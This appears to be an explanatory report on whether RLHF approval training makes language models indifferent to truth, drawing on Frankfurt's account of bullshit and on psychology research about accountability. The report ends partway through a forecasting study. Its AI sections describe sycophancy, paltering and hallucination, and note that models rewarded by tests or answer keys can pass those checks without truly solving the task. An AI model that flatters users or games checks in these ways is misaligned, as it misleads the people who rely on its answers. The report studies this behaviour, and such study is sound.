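# Does training language models for approval make them indifferent to truth?

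## What is indifference to truth, and how are language models trained for approval?

A speaker is indifferent to truth when what they assert depends little, or not at all, on what they believe to be true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this indifference the defining mark of bullshit in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, published as a book in 2005, and "bullshit" has been a technical term in philosophy ever since. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have taken up the idea because of how developers train these models. Part of the training, called approval training, rewards a model for answers that people, or other models imitating people, rate highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often approve of accurate answers, but they can also approve of inaccurate ones, and researchers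 disagree about how this difference between approval and accuracy affects a model.

### Mistakes, lies and bluffs

Take a clerk who answers customers in the chat window of an online shop. A customer asks whether the cheapest of three phones supports 5G. The clerk has a table of product features, and the 5G entry for this phone is blank. The clerk might reply in any of these ways:

- "The listing doesn't specify that."
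- "Yes, it does," because the clerk has looked at the wrong row of the table and believes the answer.
- "Yes, it does," because the clerk remembers the phone as a 4G model and wants the sale anyway.
- "Yes, it does," because customers like to hear yes. The clerk has no idea whether it is true.

Only the first reply is both honest and right about the table. The next three, all worded the same, are a mistake, a lie and a bluff. Checking the phone wouldn't distinguish them either, since all three customers got a true answer if it turns out to support 5G. The replies differ in what would have changed them. The mistaken clerk would have answered differently after reading the right row. The liar's answer also depends on what the liar believes, but states the opposite. The bluffer would have typed yes whatever was in the table.

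Frankfurt's essay distinguishes bullshitting from lying. A liar has to think they know what is true and shape the falsehood around it, so they are still responding to the truth. A bullshitter chooses statements to suit a purpose, without regard to whether they are true, which is why Frankfurt calls bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". His main illustration is an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew him in Cambridge, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she had no idea how such a dog feels. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite like that, but he takes the complaint seriously. On this reading, Wittgenstein objected because Pascal was not trying to get the description right at all. She was not lying, since she did feel awful, and she had not made a careless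 error.

So bullshit need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy. The trouble is "not what it is like, but how it was made". Even a bluffer who is usually right shouldn't be relied on. Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, gives the example of a parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but has one weak part. It will probably open, but nobody should rely on it, because it could so easily fail. Similarly, if nearly every phone in the shop supports 5G, the bluffing clerk will usually be right, but the clerk's true answers could easily have been false because they weren't based on facts about the phone.

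A listener can also learn less from a bluff than from a lie. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) imagines a friend who always understates how long he sleeps. When he claims three hours, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. If he instead has no idea how long he slept and says three because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about his sleep.

*Bullshit activities* (Easwaran, 2023) turns the contrast into a rough definition. Honest speakers and liars both mainly want the hearer to trust them and so believe what they say. The honest speaker believes it too, while the liar believes it is false. Everyone else is bullshitting, in one of two ways. Some mainly want something other than to be believed. Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator, for example, praises the Founding Fathers so that the crowd will think him a patriot, and does not much care what they conclude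 about history. Others want to be believed but have no view on whether what they say is true, like a clerk who needs the customer to count on 5G and buy the phone. Easwaran considers this second kind rarer among people, and also allows that honesty and bullshit may come in degrees, since most speakers have several aims at once.

People who study language models have other terms for untruthful answers, which don't match Frankfurt's categories. A hallucination, for example, is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, and it could be a mistake or a bluff. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which puts language models in much the same position as the clerk, distinguishes hallucinations that follow a model's inaccurate beliefs from those that disregard its beliefs.

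Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. A single sycophantic answer can look just like a lie if the model would have given the opposite answer to a neutral question. Over many conversations, sycophancy looks more like bullshit, because the model's answers follow each user's opinion whether or not that opinion is true.

Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. Asked about 5G, a paltering clerk might say that this manufacturer's phones are known for fast connections. Liang and colleagues count paltering as a form of bullshit, along with empty rhetoric (flowery language with no substance) and weasel words such as "studies suggest" and "may help". Paltering fits Frankfurt's account less well than the other forms, because someone who chooses true statements to hide a known drawback pays close attention to the facts, and in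 that respect is more like a liar than a bluffer.

### Can a language model be indifferent?

Frankfurt's essay contains two conditions for bullshit, and a speaker can meet one without the other. The first is a lack of concern with truth. The second is concealment, since Frankfurt also writes that the bullshitter necessarily deceives people about "what he is up to" by passing himself off as someone trying to inform them. Pascal's remark meets the first condition, but it is hard to find any concealment in a hoarse patient's complaint.

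*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, distinguishes soft bullshit from hard bullshit. Wyatt's *Output first* (2026) calls the paper the best-known treatment of the subject. Soft bullshit is speech that is indifferent to truth but not intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Hard bullshit adds that intention. A clerk who types yes out of habit produces soft bullshit, while one who pretends to have checked the listing produces hard bullshit. The paper concludes that chatbots produce at least soft bullshit. Whether they also produce hard bullshit depends on whether they can intend anything.

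Soft bullshit is a very wide category. Frankfurt discusses the bull session, in which friends try out opinions on religion or sex to hear how they sound. He doesn't count it as bullshit because nobody there pretends to mean what they say. Soft bullshit doesn't require concealment, so that reason for excluding bull sessions no longer applies.

Pritchard thinks that even the soft label is too strong, because only a creature with motives can be indifferent to truth. Human bullshitters want to impress, win or be liked, and they care about truth much less. A language model, he argues, doesn't want anything, so it "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". He adds that it has no beliefs either, because it predicts text statistically and does not reason or understand. This is the weakest part of his argument, since knowing that a system produces text one word at a time does not settle what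 it represents along the way, but his point about motives does not depend on it. His disagreement with Hicks and colleagues is mostly about the word, since he still holds that a model's answers share the central defect of bullshit, which is that they could easily have been false even when they are true.

Wyatt prefers to judge the outputs rather than the speaker's attitudes. He starts from an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who give three reasons for the change. First, models that developers have tuned for correctness seem to track the truth at least partly, so total indifference describes them poorly. Second, comparing a model with an unconcerned person assumes that the model could have been concerned. Third, if every output is soft bullshit, the term no longer distinguishes some outputs from others. Wyatt contrasts a chatbot that lists five nonexistent articles with one that finds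 real flaws in a draft paper, and most people would call only the list bullshit.

On Wyatt's own definition, an assertion is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry but it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a French menu lists "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and the waiter brings sardines in oil. The name matches the dish, but it doesn't help a visitor decide what to order.

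This is a reasonable account of how people use the word, and it avoids the problem of machine minds. But it doesn't distinguish between the mistake, the lie and the bluff in the 5G example. All three count as bullshit if the phone lacks 5G, because they are equally useless to the customer, and none does if the phone has it. Testing whether a type of training weakens the connection between a model's answers and its view of the facts requires a definition that mentions that connection.

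Other writers still treat indifference to truth as an attitude but define it by behaviour. Liang and colleagues speak of a system's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it in fact prioritises, and its "effective belief", meaning how it internally represents reality. They offer this as an alternative to the view of Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who deny that a model has beliefs in any meaningful sense and look to its designers' intentions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and defines bullshit by the process that produces it. On this view, which the paper calls "bullshit without bullshitter", any system is bullshitting if its reward does not take accuracy into account. This definition assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether such a reward makes a model indifferent to truth. The model could still be truthful if the answers that earned the reward happened to be the true ones.

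From here on, this report uses "indifference to truth" in the behavioural sense, meaning that what a model asserts depends little or not at all on its internal beliefs. A model's internal belief about a statement is the probability it assigns to that statement when asked about it separately. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

One answer is not enough to show indifference in this sense. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether each of 200 phones has 5G, and the model internally puts the chance at about 90% for half of them and about 10% for the rest. A sincere model will mostly answer yes for the first hundred and no for the others, and a consistent liar will do the opposite. An indifferent model will say yes about equally often for both groups. Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a score, the Bullshit Index, which is one minus the absolute correlation between internal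 beliefs and explicit claims. The behavioural sense cannot separate soft bullshit from hard, because it does not consider whether the model is hiding anything.

### How approval training works

The usual training sequence has five steps. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, and developers have since varied it in many ways.

Training begins with predicting text. A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. In Landes's example, a model that receives "I knocked my pencil off of my" might give "desk" a probability of 50%, "table" 10%, "notebook" 5% and "legislate" almost zero. To write, the program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of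 text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The text has no labels marking which sentences are true. The model learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because that is what people write.

Landes argues that chatbots bullshit because a system that only predicts words has nothing in it that could care about the right answer. His case rests on text prediction alone, but chatbots also go through later training. A model trained only to predict text may continue a customer's question about 5G with three more customer questions, since web pages often look like that. Developers therefore usually train it next on sample conversations that people have written, so that it replies like an assistant, and then train it for approval.

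The developer then collects comparisons. The model writes two or more replies to the same request, and a rater marks which is better. Raters are often people working from written guidelines, and the criteria may include accuracy as well as helpfulness and good manners. Raters can also be other models that imitate such people. The resulting data contain the rater's preference for each request, but not the reason for it.

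People cannot rate the huge number of replies that the last step calls for, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This reward model reads a request and a reply and gives the reply a score. The usual way to link scores to choices is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to about 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A score estimates how well a reply would do with raters against other replies to the same request, not the probability that the reply is true.

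The last step of RLHF is reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Without a constraint, the language model would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, including strange text unlike anything the raters saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the replies become less probable under the version of the model that this step started from. The penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, and developers choose how large to make it. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. This is still approval training, because the raters' preferences still supply the training signal.

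For some tasks, the reward can come from an automatic check instead of approval. Developers can run code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether given inputs produce the right outputs. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the final answer with the key. The reinforcement learning works much as before, but the score depends on the check, so a wrong answer gets no reward however persuasive its explanation. These checks cover only what their authors thought to test. Code that passes every test may still fail on other inputs, and a lucky guess at the final answer gets the same reward as an answer supported by a proof.

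Developers often use both sorts of reward on the same model, and some rewards combine the two, as when a grader model compares an essay with a reference answer. The choice depends largely on whether anyone has an answer to check against. For the phone with the blank entry, a program could reward "The listing doesn't specify that", but only if someone had decided beforehand that this is the right reply when an entry is blank. If the reward is based on approval, it depends on what the rater thinks of the reply.

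## What makes people speak without regard for the truth?

People also often talk to win someone's approval, and Frankfurt suspected that circumstances explain much of their bullshit. He called it "unavoidable" whenever someone has to talk about a subject they know nothing about. Psychologists had studied lying at length but had hardly looked at what leads people to bullshit until 2018, when John Petrocelli, a social psychologist at Wake Forest University, reported two experiments on it in *Antecedents of bullshitting*. His laboratory has done most of the experimental work on the subject since.

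He tested two explanations. The first is that people bullshit because they feel an obligation to answer, whether or not they have grounds for an opinion. The second is that they bullshit when they expect an easy pass, meaning that an unfounded claim is likely to go unchallenged. The audience may know too little to object, like the conclusion, or never get a chance to reply. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's claims to someone else, should make a pass harder to get. In the online shop, a manager who wants a definite answer to every chat message creates an obligation to answer, and a customer who knows nothing about phones gives the clerk an easy pass.

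### Why did Jim leave the race?

For the first experiment, Petrocelli recruited 594 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They thought the study was about how people explain the behaviour of others. They read about a man called Jim, who was running for city council and was ahead in some polls but withdrew a month before the election. Petrocelli then invited them to list five possible reasons why he withdrew, along with any related thoughts.

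The fullest account of the design is by Jarrett (2018), in *The results are in from the first study*, written for the British Psychological Society. Petrocelli varied three things:

- **Knowledge.** Half the participants had read 13 facts about Jim beforehand, for example that he liked to be admired. The others had read about an unrelated person.
- **Obligation to answer.** Half saw a notice telling them that they didn't have to list any reasons.
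- **Audience.** Half expected judges who knew Jim extremely well to score their reasons. The others expected judges who did not know him.

Combining these gives eight groups of about 74 people each.

The obligation was mild. Smithsonian magazine's *Study Looks at Why We All Spew So Much BS* reports that half the participants were ordered to write something, but Poynter (2018), a journalism institute whose report quotes the paper at length, describes the difference as a notice that only one group saw. Jarrett describes it similarly. If Poynter and Jarrett are right, the "obliged" participants faced only an ordinary request that didn't mention they could decline.

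Afterwards, the participants rated how concerned they had been with genuine evidence and established knowledge when giving their reasons. Petrocelli counted low concern as bullshitting. He didn't use the word in the study because people disagree about what it means and few would readily admit to doing it.

All three changes made a difference. People reported less bullshitting if they had read the facts about Jim, if they had permission to skip the task, or if they expected judges who knew him. The effect of the facts is close to being built in, since a person who knows nothing about Jim has little evidence to be concerned with. The other two effects are more informative because they depended on each other. Quartz's *Are you inadvertently encouraging your colleagues to bullshit you?* puts the groups in order:

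| | Judges did not know Jim | Judges knew Jim well |
|---|---|---|
| No notice that answering was optional | Most bullshitting | Slightly less |
| Notice that answering was optional | Still common | Least |

People who were free to say nothing bullshitted less when they knew their judges were well informed. This made much less difference to people who felt they had to say something. Jarrett reports that obliged participants with no information about Jim bullshitted a lot even when they knew their judges were better informed. Petrocelli concluded that the obligation to answer was the stronger influence. The press accounts rank the groups but don't give the size of the gaps between them, so it is hard to say how much stronger it was.

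The paper's abstract seems to contradict this. It says that bullshitting increased only when the expectation to have an opinion and the cues to show concern for evidence were both weak. Taken literally, that means people under the least obligation bullshitted most. But the highlights printed with it say that people bullshit when they are "obligated to communicate about things they know little about". The abstract's sentence probably means that ignorant judges noticeably increased bullshitting only among people who were free to skip the task. This reading fits the order of the groups in Quartz. It also fits a passage Poynter quotes from the paper, which says that people who don't expect to get away with bullshit seem willing to produce it only if they feel obliged to give an opinion.

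If so, either condition was enough to produce bullshit. According to Quartz, a majority of the people who were allowed to stay silent but had ignorant judges still wrote down opinions they had made up. People who felt that they had to answer also bullshitted, even when their judges were experts. Only the group with both permission to skip and well-informed judges held back, which suggests that addressing one condition may achieve little while the other remains.

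### Writing for a professor

In the Jim experiment, the judges' ignorance gave participants an easy pass. Petrocelli's second experiment tested whether a reader's agreement could do the same. Participants justified their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Petrocelli told one group to write with complete candour and did not mention a reader. The other participants expected a sociology professor with expertise on these issues to assess what they wrote, and expected to defend it in a recorded discussion. Petrocelli told some of them that the professor shared their views, others that he opposed them, and the rest nothing about what he thought.

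People who expected a professor to disagree with them reported the least bullshitting. Those who weren't told who their reader would be reported more, as did those who expected the professor to agree. The friendly and hostile professors were equally expert and equally able to spot an unfounded claim, and differed only in how likely they seemed to object. An audience's knowledge is therefore not enough to deter bullshitting, because the speaker must also expect the audience to use it.

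Accounts differ about the participants who did not know the professor's views. Schley (2018), in *What Makes Us Okay With Bullshitting?*, writes that they bullshitted less, as did those facing an opponent. Jarrett doesn't include them among the people who bullshitted more or describe them as the group that bullshitted least, which would fit a result in between. If they did bullshit less, that would match older research on accountability, in which people tend to think harder when they don't know their readers' views.

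Accounts of the study also disagree about who took part. Poynter and Smithsonian magazine both report 234 undergraduates from psychology courses, Jarrett calls them online participants, and Quartz reports 180 people. The figure of 234 is probably right, because Poynter follows the paper closely. Quartz describes only the groups that expected an expert reader, and 180 may be the number of people in those groups. Smithsonian magazine also says each student gave four opinions, one under each condition, whereas the other accounts describe four separate groups.

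### What did the ratings measure?

Both experiments rely on self-reports. Jarrett regrets that Petrocelli did not include an objective measure, or at least have someone else assess the answers.

The ratings may partly have measured guessing rather than bullshit. Petrocelli asked for *possible* reasons why Jim withdrew. Someone who wrote "perhaps a relative fell ill" had no evidence for it, but the wording of the task had already marked it as a guess. Such an answer is closer to the tentative talk of a bull session than to a clerk's claim to a customer that a phone has 5G. The second experiment has less of this problem because people were defending their own opinions on public questions.

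The conditions may also have changed what people were willing to admit. A student who expects to argue with a hostile expert has a reason to remember their reasoning as careful, or to describe it that way. Accountability would then lower the self-ratings even if it didn't change what the student wrote. Assessors who read the answers without knowing which group they came from could have settled this. The objection is weaker for the finding on obligation, since telling people that answering is optional gives them no obvious motive to rate their answers more kindly.

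The ratings also don't show what people did when they stopped bullshitting. They could have thought harder about the evidence, added qualifications, or written less. Petrocelli warned that asking for evidence can be a "conversation killer", which may stop the bullshit without making anyone's claims better founded.

Finally, participants had very little at stake. Jarrett points out that giving an opinion about a fictional candidate on a survey website is very different from a colleague confidently advising you on how to stay healthy. People may be more careless when nothing depends on their answer, but they also have less reason to bluff. Schley adds that the discussions with the professor were rather passive, and that Petrocelli did not account for participants' cognitive abilities. The point about cognitive abilities is less serious, because random assignment should spread able people fairly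 evenly over the groups.

### Does accountability always restrain people?

Two years later, Petrocelli, Watson and Hirt (2020) tested whether accountability still curbs bullshitting in people who are mentally tired. They reasoned that bullshitting takes much less effort than basing a claim on evidence. *Self-regulatory aspects of bullshitting and bullshit detection* reports two experiments, with 210 and 214 participants. In both, people refrained from bullshitting only if they expected to be held accountable and had enough "self-regulatory resources", the mental energy that people supposedly use to control their own behaviour. People with depleted resources were also more receptive to other people's bullshit and worse at detecting it. Petrocelli gave Quartz a similar explanation for bullshit at work, saying that people with a deadline lose interest in evidence because they would rather finish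 the task than look things up.

The finding about tiredness needs caution because it comes from research on ego depletion, the idea that one demanding task leaves people with less self-control for the next. Two large replication projects, led by Hagger in 2016 and Vohs in 2021, tested this idea in dozens of laboratories and found effects close to zero. Those results also cast doubt on the accountability finding. Accountability reduced bullshitting only among people who were not depleted, and if depletion has little or no effect, there is no good reason why accountability should have worked only on them.

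A person's position may matter too. *The Roles of Expert Power and Legitimate Power in Bullshitting Behavior* (Connolly, 2022), a thesis that Petrocelli supervised, describes an experiment with 208 students at Wake Forest. Students were assigned legitimate power (from a position of authority), expert power (from superior knowledge), or, in the control group, neither. Within each group, some expected to be held accountable and others didn't. Accountability lowered self-reported bullshitting in the control group, made no difference among those with expert power, and raised it among those with legitimate power.

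Connolly had not predicted this. Connolly's earlier study with Petrocelli had found nearly the reverse, that accountability reduced bullshitting only among people with high power. People in authority who have to answer questions may also feel obliged to have the answers, so holding them accountable, which was meant to make bullshitting harder to get away with, could add to that obligation. But there were only about 35 students in each combination of conditions, so the surprising pattern may well be due to chance.

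No outside laboratory seems to have repeated the 2018 experiments. The latest work from Petrocelli's own laboratory is about listeners. It has some bearing on the easy pass, since speakers can expect one only if audiences are lenient. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran. In the first, 204 undergraduates rated how likely 42 statements, half of them false, were to be true. They rated the same statements as more likely to be true when they thought the source was a known bullshitter rather than a known liar, though they trusted an average person more than either.

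The second experiment, with 293 students, relied on people's tendency to believe statements more after seeing them several times. After reading the statements, some students learned that the author had included obvious lies, and they corrected their judgments. Others learned that the author had written with no regard for the truth, and they kept rating the repeated falsehoods as true. A third experiment, with 318 students, found the same pattern when everyone knew that exactly half the statements were false. Petrocelli notes that participants in these studies reacted to a description of the source and didn't watch anyone bullshit. Still, the results suggest that a speaker who expects people to accept an unfounded claim will often be right. Frankfurt had similarly observed that people tend to shrug off bullshit but react to lies with outrage.

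### Opinions on a law that never existed

Survey researchers have studied how people respond when they feel obliged to answer, without asking them to rate their own honesty. George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues asked people whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. *Uninformed Opinions*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, reports that about a third of the respondents took a position, and that up to 10% still did when the question offered "no opinion" as a choice.

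So the extra choice removed about two thirds of the opinions, or more. The respondents who dropped out knew no less about the act than those who judged it, since nobody knew anything about it. Bishop and colleagues returned to the subject in a 1986 paper subtitled *The Pressure to Answer Survey Questions*. That pressure is much like the pressure in the Jim experiment. Nobody had to pretend to know the act. Most people said they didn't know even when the question didn't offer that option, and offering it was usually enough for the rest.

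This is better evidence for the obligation to answer than the self-ratings are, because the opinions were certainly unfounded. The results would be harder to interpret with a real law, because some people who choose "no opinion" do have a view but would rather not work it out. The option would therefore remove informed answers along with empty ones. The surveys did not test the easy pass, since they did not vary who would hear the answers. The evidence for that condition comes from self-ratings, nearly all of them collected at Wake Forest.

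People who judge an invented law are less obviously bullshitting. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that did not exist, and looked at who they were. If these people answered at random, by what the paper calls a "mental coin flip", their answers would be unrelated to their other views. Sturgis and Smith concluded that people instead try to work out what the question probably means and then answer it in their own terms, drawing on party loyalties and current political debate.

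Suppose someone guesses that the Public Affairs Act is a scheme for government publicity, dislikes government spending, and says that Congress should repeal it. The answer is sincere up to a point, because it expresses a real opinion about government, and someone with different politics would have answered differently. But it doesn't rest on any belief about the act, and the respondent hasn't said that they were guessing what the act was. A reader of the results would conclude that the public had a view of this law. People can therefore give answers that follow a sensible pattern while being indifferent to whether a particular claim is true, so coherent opinions don't prove that someone knows the subject.

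Sturgis and Smith also found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a policy that didn't exist. Earlier American research had found such answers mostly among the less educated. The effect of interest was stronger when the interviewer asked about it first, probably because people who have just said they follow politics feel they ought to have a view on the next question, which is another form of obligation to answer. Political knowledge made invented opinions less likely, as the facts about Jim had done, but its effect was weaker than that of interest.

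Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green of Nuffield College, Oxford, reached a related conclusion by asking people which new British political parties they had heard of. Some were real, such as the Brexit Party, and the researchers had made up others. UnHerd (2021) reports that following politics closely did not guarantee accuracy. Unlike Bishop's task, theirs asked only whether people recognised a name, so a false yes could be an honest slip of memory. A memory slip is a less likely explanation for an opinion on the Public Affairs Act.

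Psychologists call this tendency overclaiming, and researchers can use it to check whether people's own accounts of their bullshitting agree with what they do. In *The Bullshitting Frequency Scale*, Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2020) developed a questionnaire that asks people how often they bullshit in daily life. They found that bullshitting was distinct from lying, and that people's answers were related to overclaiming, though not strongly. The correlation between overclaiming and bullshitting to impress people was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

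Janičík and Čavojová, at the Slovak Academy of Sciences, did not find even that. In *A Better Bullshitter Does Not Have to Be a Bigger Bullshitter* (2025), they asked 390 adults to rate their familiarity with ten concepts from 1 (never heard of it) to 5 (know it well). Four of the concepts were invented, including "subjunctive scaling", "declarative fraction" and "genetic autonomy". Nearly a quarter of participants said they had never heard of any of the four. The rest claimed at least some familiarity with one or more of them, but the average rating was below 2, and people may reasonably feel that they have seen a phrase like "genetic autonomy" before.

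The participants also filled in the questionnaire by Littrell and colleagues. Claimed familiarity with the invented concepts had a correlation of 0.09 with bullshitting to impress and 0.02 with bullshitting to avoid a direct answer, neither distinguishable from zero. Janičík and Čavojová suggest that their result may differ from the earlier one because they used a different overclaiming task, and they doubt that overclaiming captures the same thing as bullshitting. Their result means that a person's report of bullshitting is weak evidence of how readily they will claim to know about something that doesn't exist. It does not refute Petrocelli's experiments, in which people rated something they had just written, which is easier than estimating a habit.

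## When does having to answer to others make people more careful?

Petrocelli's students reported the least bullshitting when they expected to defend their opinions to a professor who disagreed with them. In a much earlier study, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) also had people justify their views on affirmative action, nuclear weapons and capital punishment, but they analysed what the participants wrote instead of asking them how careful they had been. Accountability did not always make people more careful. Some thought harder, while others moved towards their audience's opinions or looked for reasons why they had been right.

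### Known and unknown audiences

The 325 participants gave their opinions on those three issues and on tuition fees at the University of California. The experimenter told one group that their answers were anonymous and would go to researchers at another institution. Everyone else expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some learned that this person was consistently liberal, some that the person was consistently conservative, and some learned nothing about the person's politics.

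The order of the tasks also varied within each group. Some participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts on an issue before they marked their position on rating scales, while others marked the scales first. All of them knew from the start whether they had an audience. Those who did expected their conversation partner to see the ratings, but the instructions described the written thoughts as confidential.

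Trained scorers then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1. One who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. To get a 5, a participant had to connect such considerations, for example by working out when one should outweigh the other. The averages were as follows, with positions also on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most liberal:

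| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience took positions more than a point further to the left than those expecting a conservative one. The 1989 experiment assigned audiences at random, so the two groups should have started with similar opinions. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led this research, describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own once the audience has gone. The experiment did not follow people long enough to see whether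 this happened.

The expected audience changed people's confidential thoughts as well as their stated positions. People expecting to talk with a liberal wrote down an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 for people with no audience and 0.93 for those expecting a conservative. When Tetlock and colleagues controlled for these thoughts, the audience's effect on people's positions shrank but did not disappear. Some participants had probably talked themselves into part of the audience's view while imagining the conversation, so they were fairly sincere when they stated it. Comparing people's claims with their private beliefs would miss this sort of conformity, because the beliefs have changed too.

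People who did not know their audience's views couldn't take this route. If they wrote their thoughts first, they produced the most complex ones, apparently because they tried to anticipate objections from any direction. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism". The effect was reliable but modest. Their complexity scores averaged 2.05, well below the 3 scorers gave someone who saw two sides of the question.

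The same unknown audience had the opposite effect on people who had already taken a position. Whether they expected this audience, a liberal or a conservative, their thoughts were less complex than those of people with no audience, because they were defending themselves. Taking a position first was not enough to cause this, since it made almost no difference to people whose answers were anonymous.

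Taking a position first also stopped people from conforming, even though they already knew who their audience would be. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform almost automatically, whichever task came first. They concluded that participants needed time to imagine their audience's point of view.

Researchers have also linked defensiveness to a more expensive mistake, in which people who must answer for a failing project put more money into it, but this link is less certain. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, notes that Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect and failed in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (2021).

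### When does accountability improve judgment?

Complex thoughts are not necessarily accurate, and nobody can mark an opinion on capital punishment as correct. Other experiments have used questions with known answers. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe one in which people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions made better ones and judged more realistically how likely they were to be right. In another experiment, where people judged a legal case, accountability improved their memory of the evidence and stopped the earliest evidence from having too much influence. According to Sluga, though, it helped only if people knew before they began that they would be held accountable.

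Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research up to that point and concluded that accountability improves judgment under fairly narrow conditions:

- **People know about it in advance.** If they find out after taking a position, they tend to defend it.
- **They don't know what the audience thinks.** If they do, agreeing is easier than working out the answer.
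- **They respect the audience and believe it wants accuracy.** An audience that wants something else gives people a reason to supply that instead.
- **The audience asks how they reached the judgment.** People then have to prepare an account of their reasoning as well as a conclusion.

Few people at work have an audience like this. A shop clerk usually knows what the manager wants to hear, and the manager may care more about the sale than about getting the facts about 5G right. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

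Even under good conditions, accountability makes some errors worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict things about people, such as the grades of a student called Robert. Some students learned only how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. The experimenters told everyone that they did not have to use the information. The irrelevant facts still made people's predictions less extreme, as if they weakened the evidence about studying, and the effect was stronger among students who expected to justify their predictions.

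Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability led people to use more information but did not help them tell which information was useful. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* similarly limits the benefit to errors caused by overlooking relevant evidence. A clerk who expects questions from the manager may read the whole listing and find the 5G entry. If the entry is blank, the clerk may treat the phone's colour or the size of its box as a clue.

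### Asking how, or checking the result

Lerner and Tetlock's last condition concerns what the audience asks about. People may have to answer for how they reached a judgment (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). A manager can check the clerk's process by asking where the 5G claim came from, or check outcomes by counting how many of the clerk's answers were right.

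Psychologists long preferred holding people accountable for their reasoning (process accountability) to holding them accountable for their results (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability led to better-calibrated probability estimates and a more thorough search for information. One explanation is that people know what to do when asked for good reasoning, while a demand for good results, which may depend partly on luck, creates pressure without guidance on how to succeed.

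Later research has made the choice between process and outcome accountability less clear. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people learned to predict something from several clues. Process accountability gave better results than outcome accountability when the right answer was a weighted sum of the clues, but not when the clues affected one another and no such sum would work. People seem to handle these harder tasks by remembering similar cases, and having to explain their method does little to help them remember.

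A further test, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), found no benefit for either sort of task. In the first experiment, 144 people estimated how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length. Some had to explain their estimates on randomly chosen turns, well enough for another person to reproduce them. They were no more or less accurate than the rest, and a second experiment with a simpler rule had the same result. The only effect was that people were less confident on the turns when they had to explain. During training, however, everyone earned points for accuracy and saw the right answer after each estimate. People who are already rewarded for accuracy and told at once when they are wrong may have little to gain from explaining themselves.

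The largest experiment supports checking people's results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-month forecasting tournament in which 1,850 people answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Participants gave probabilities and could revise them until the outcome was known.

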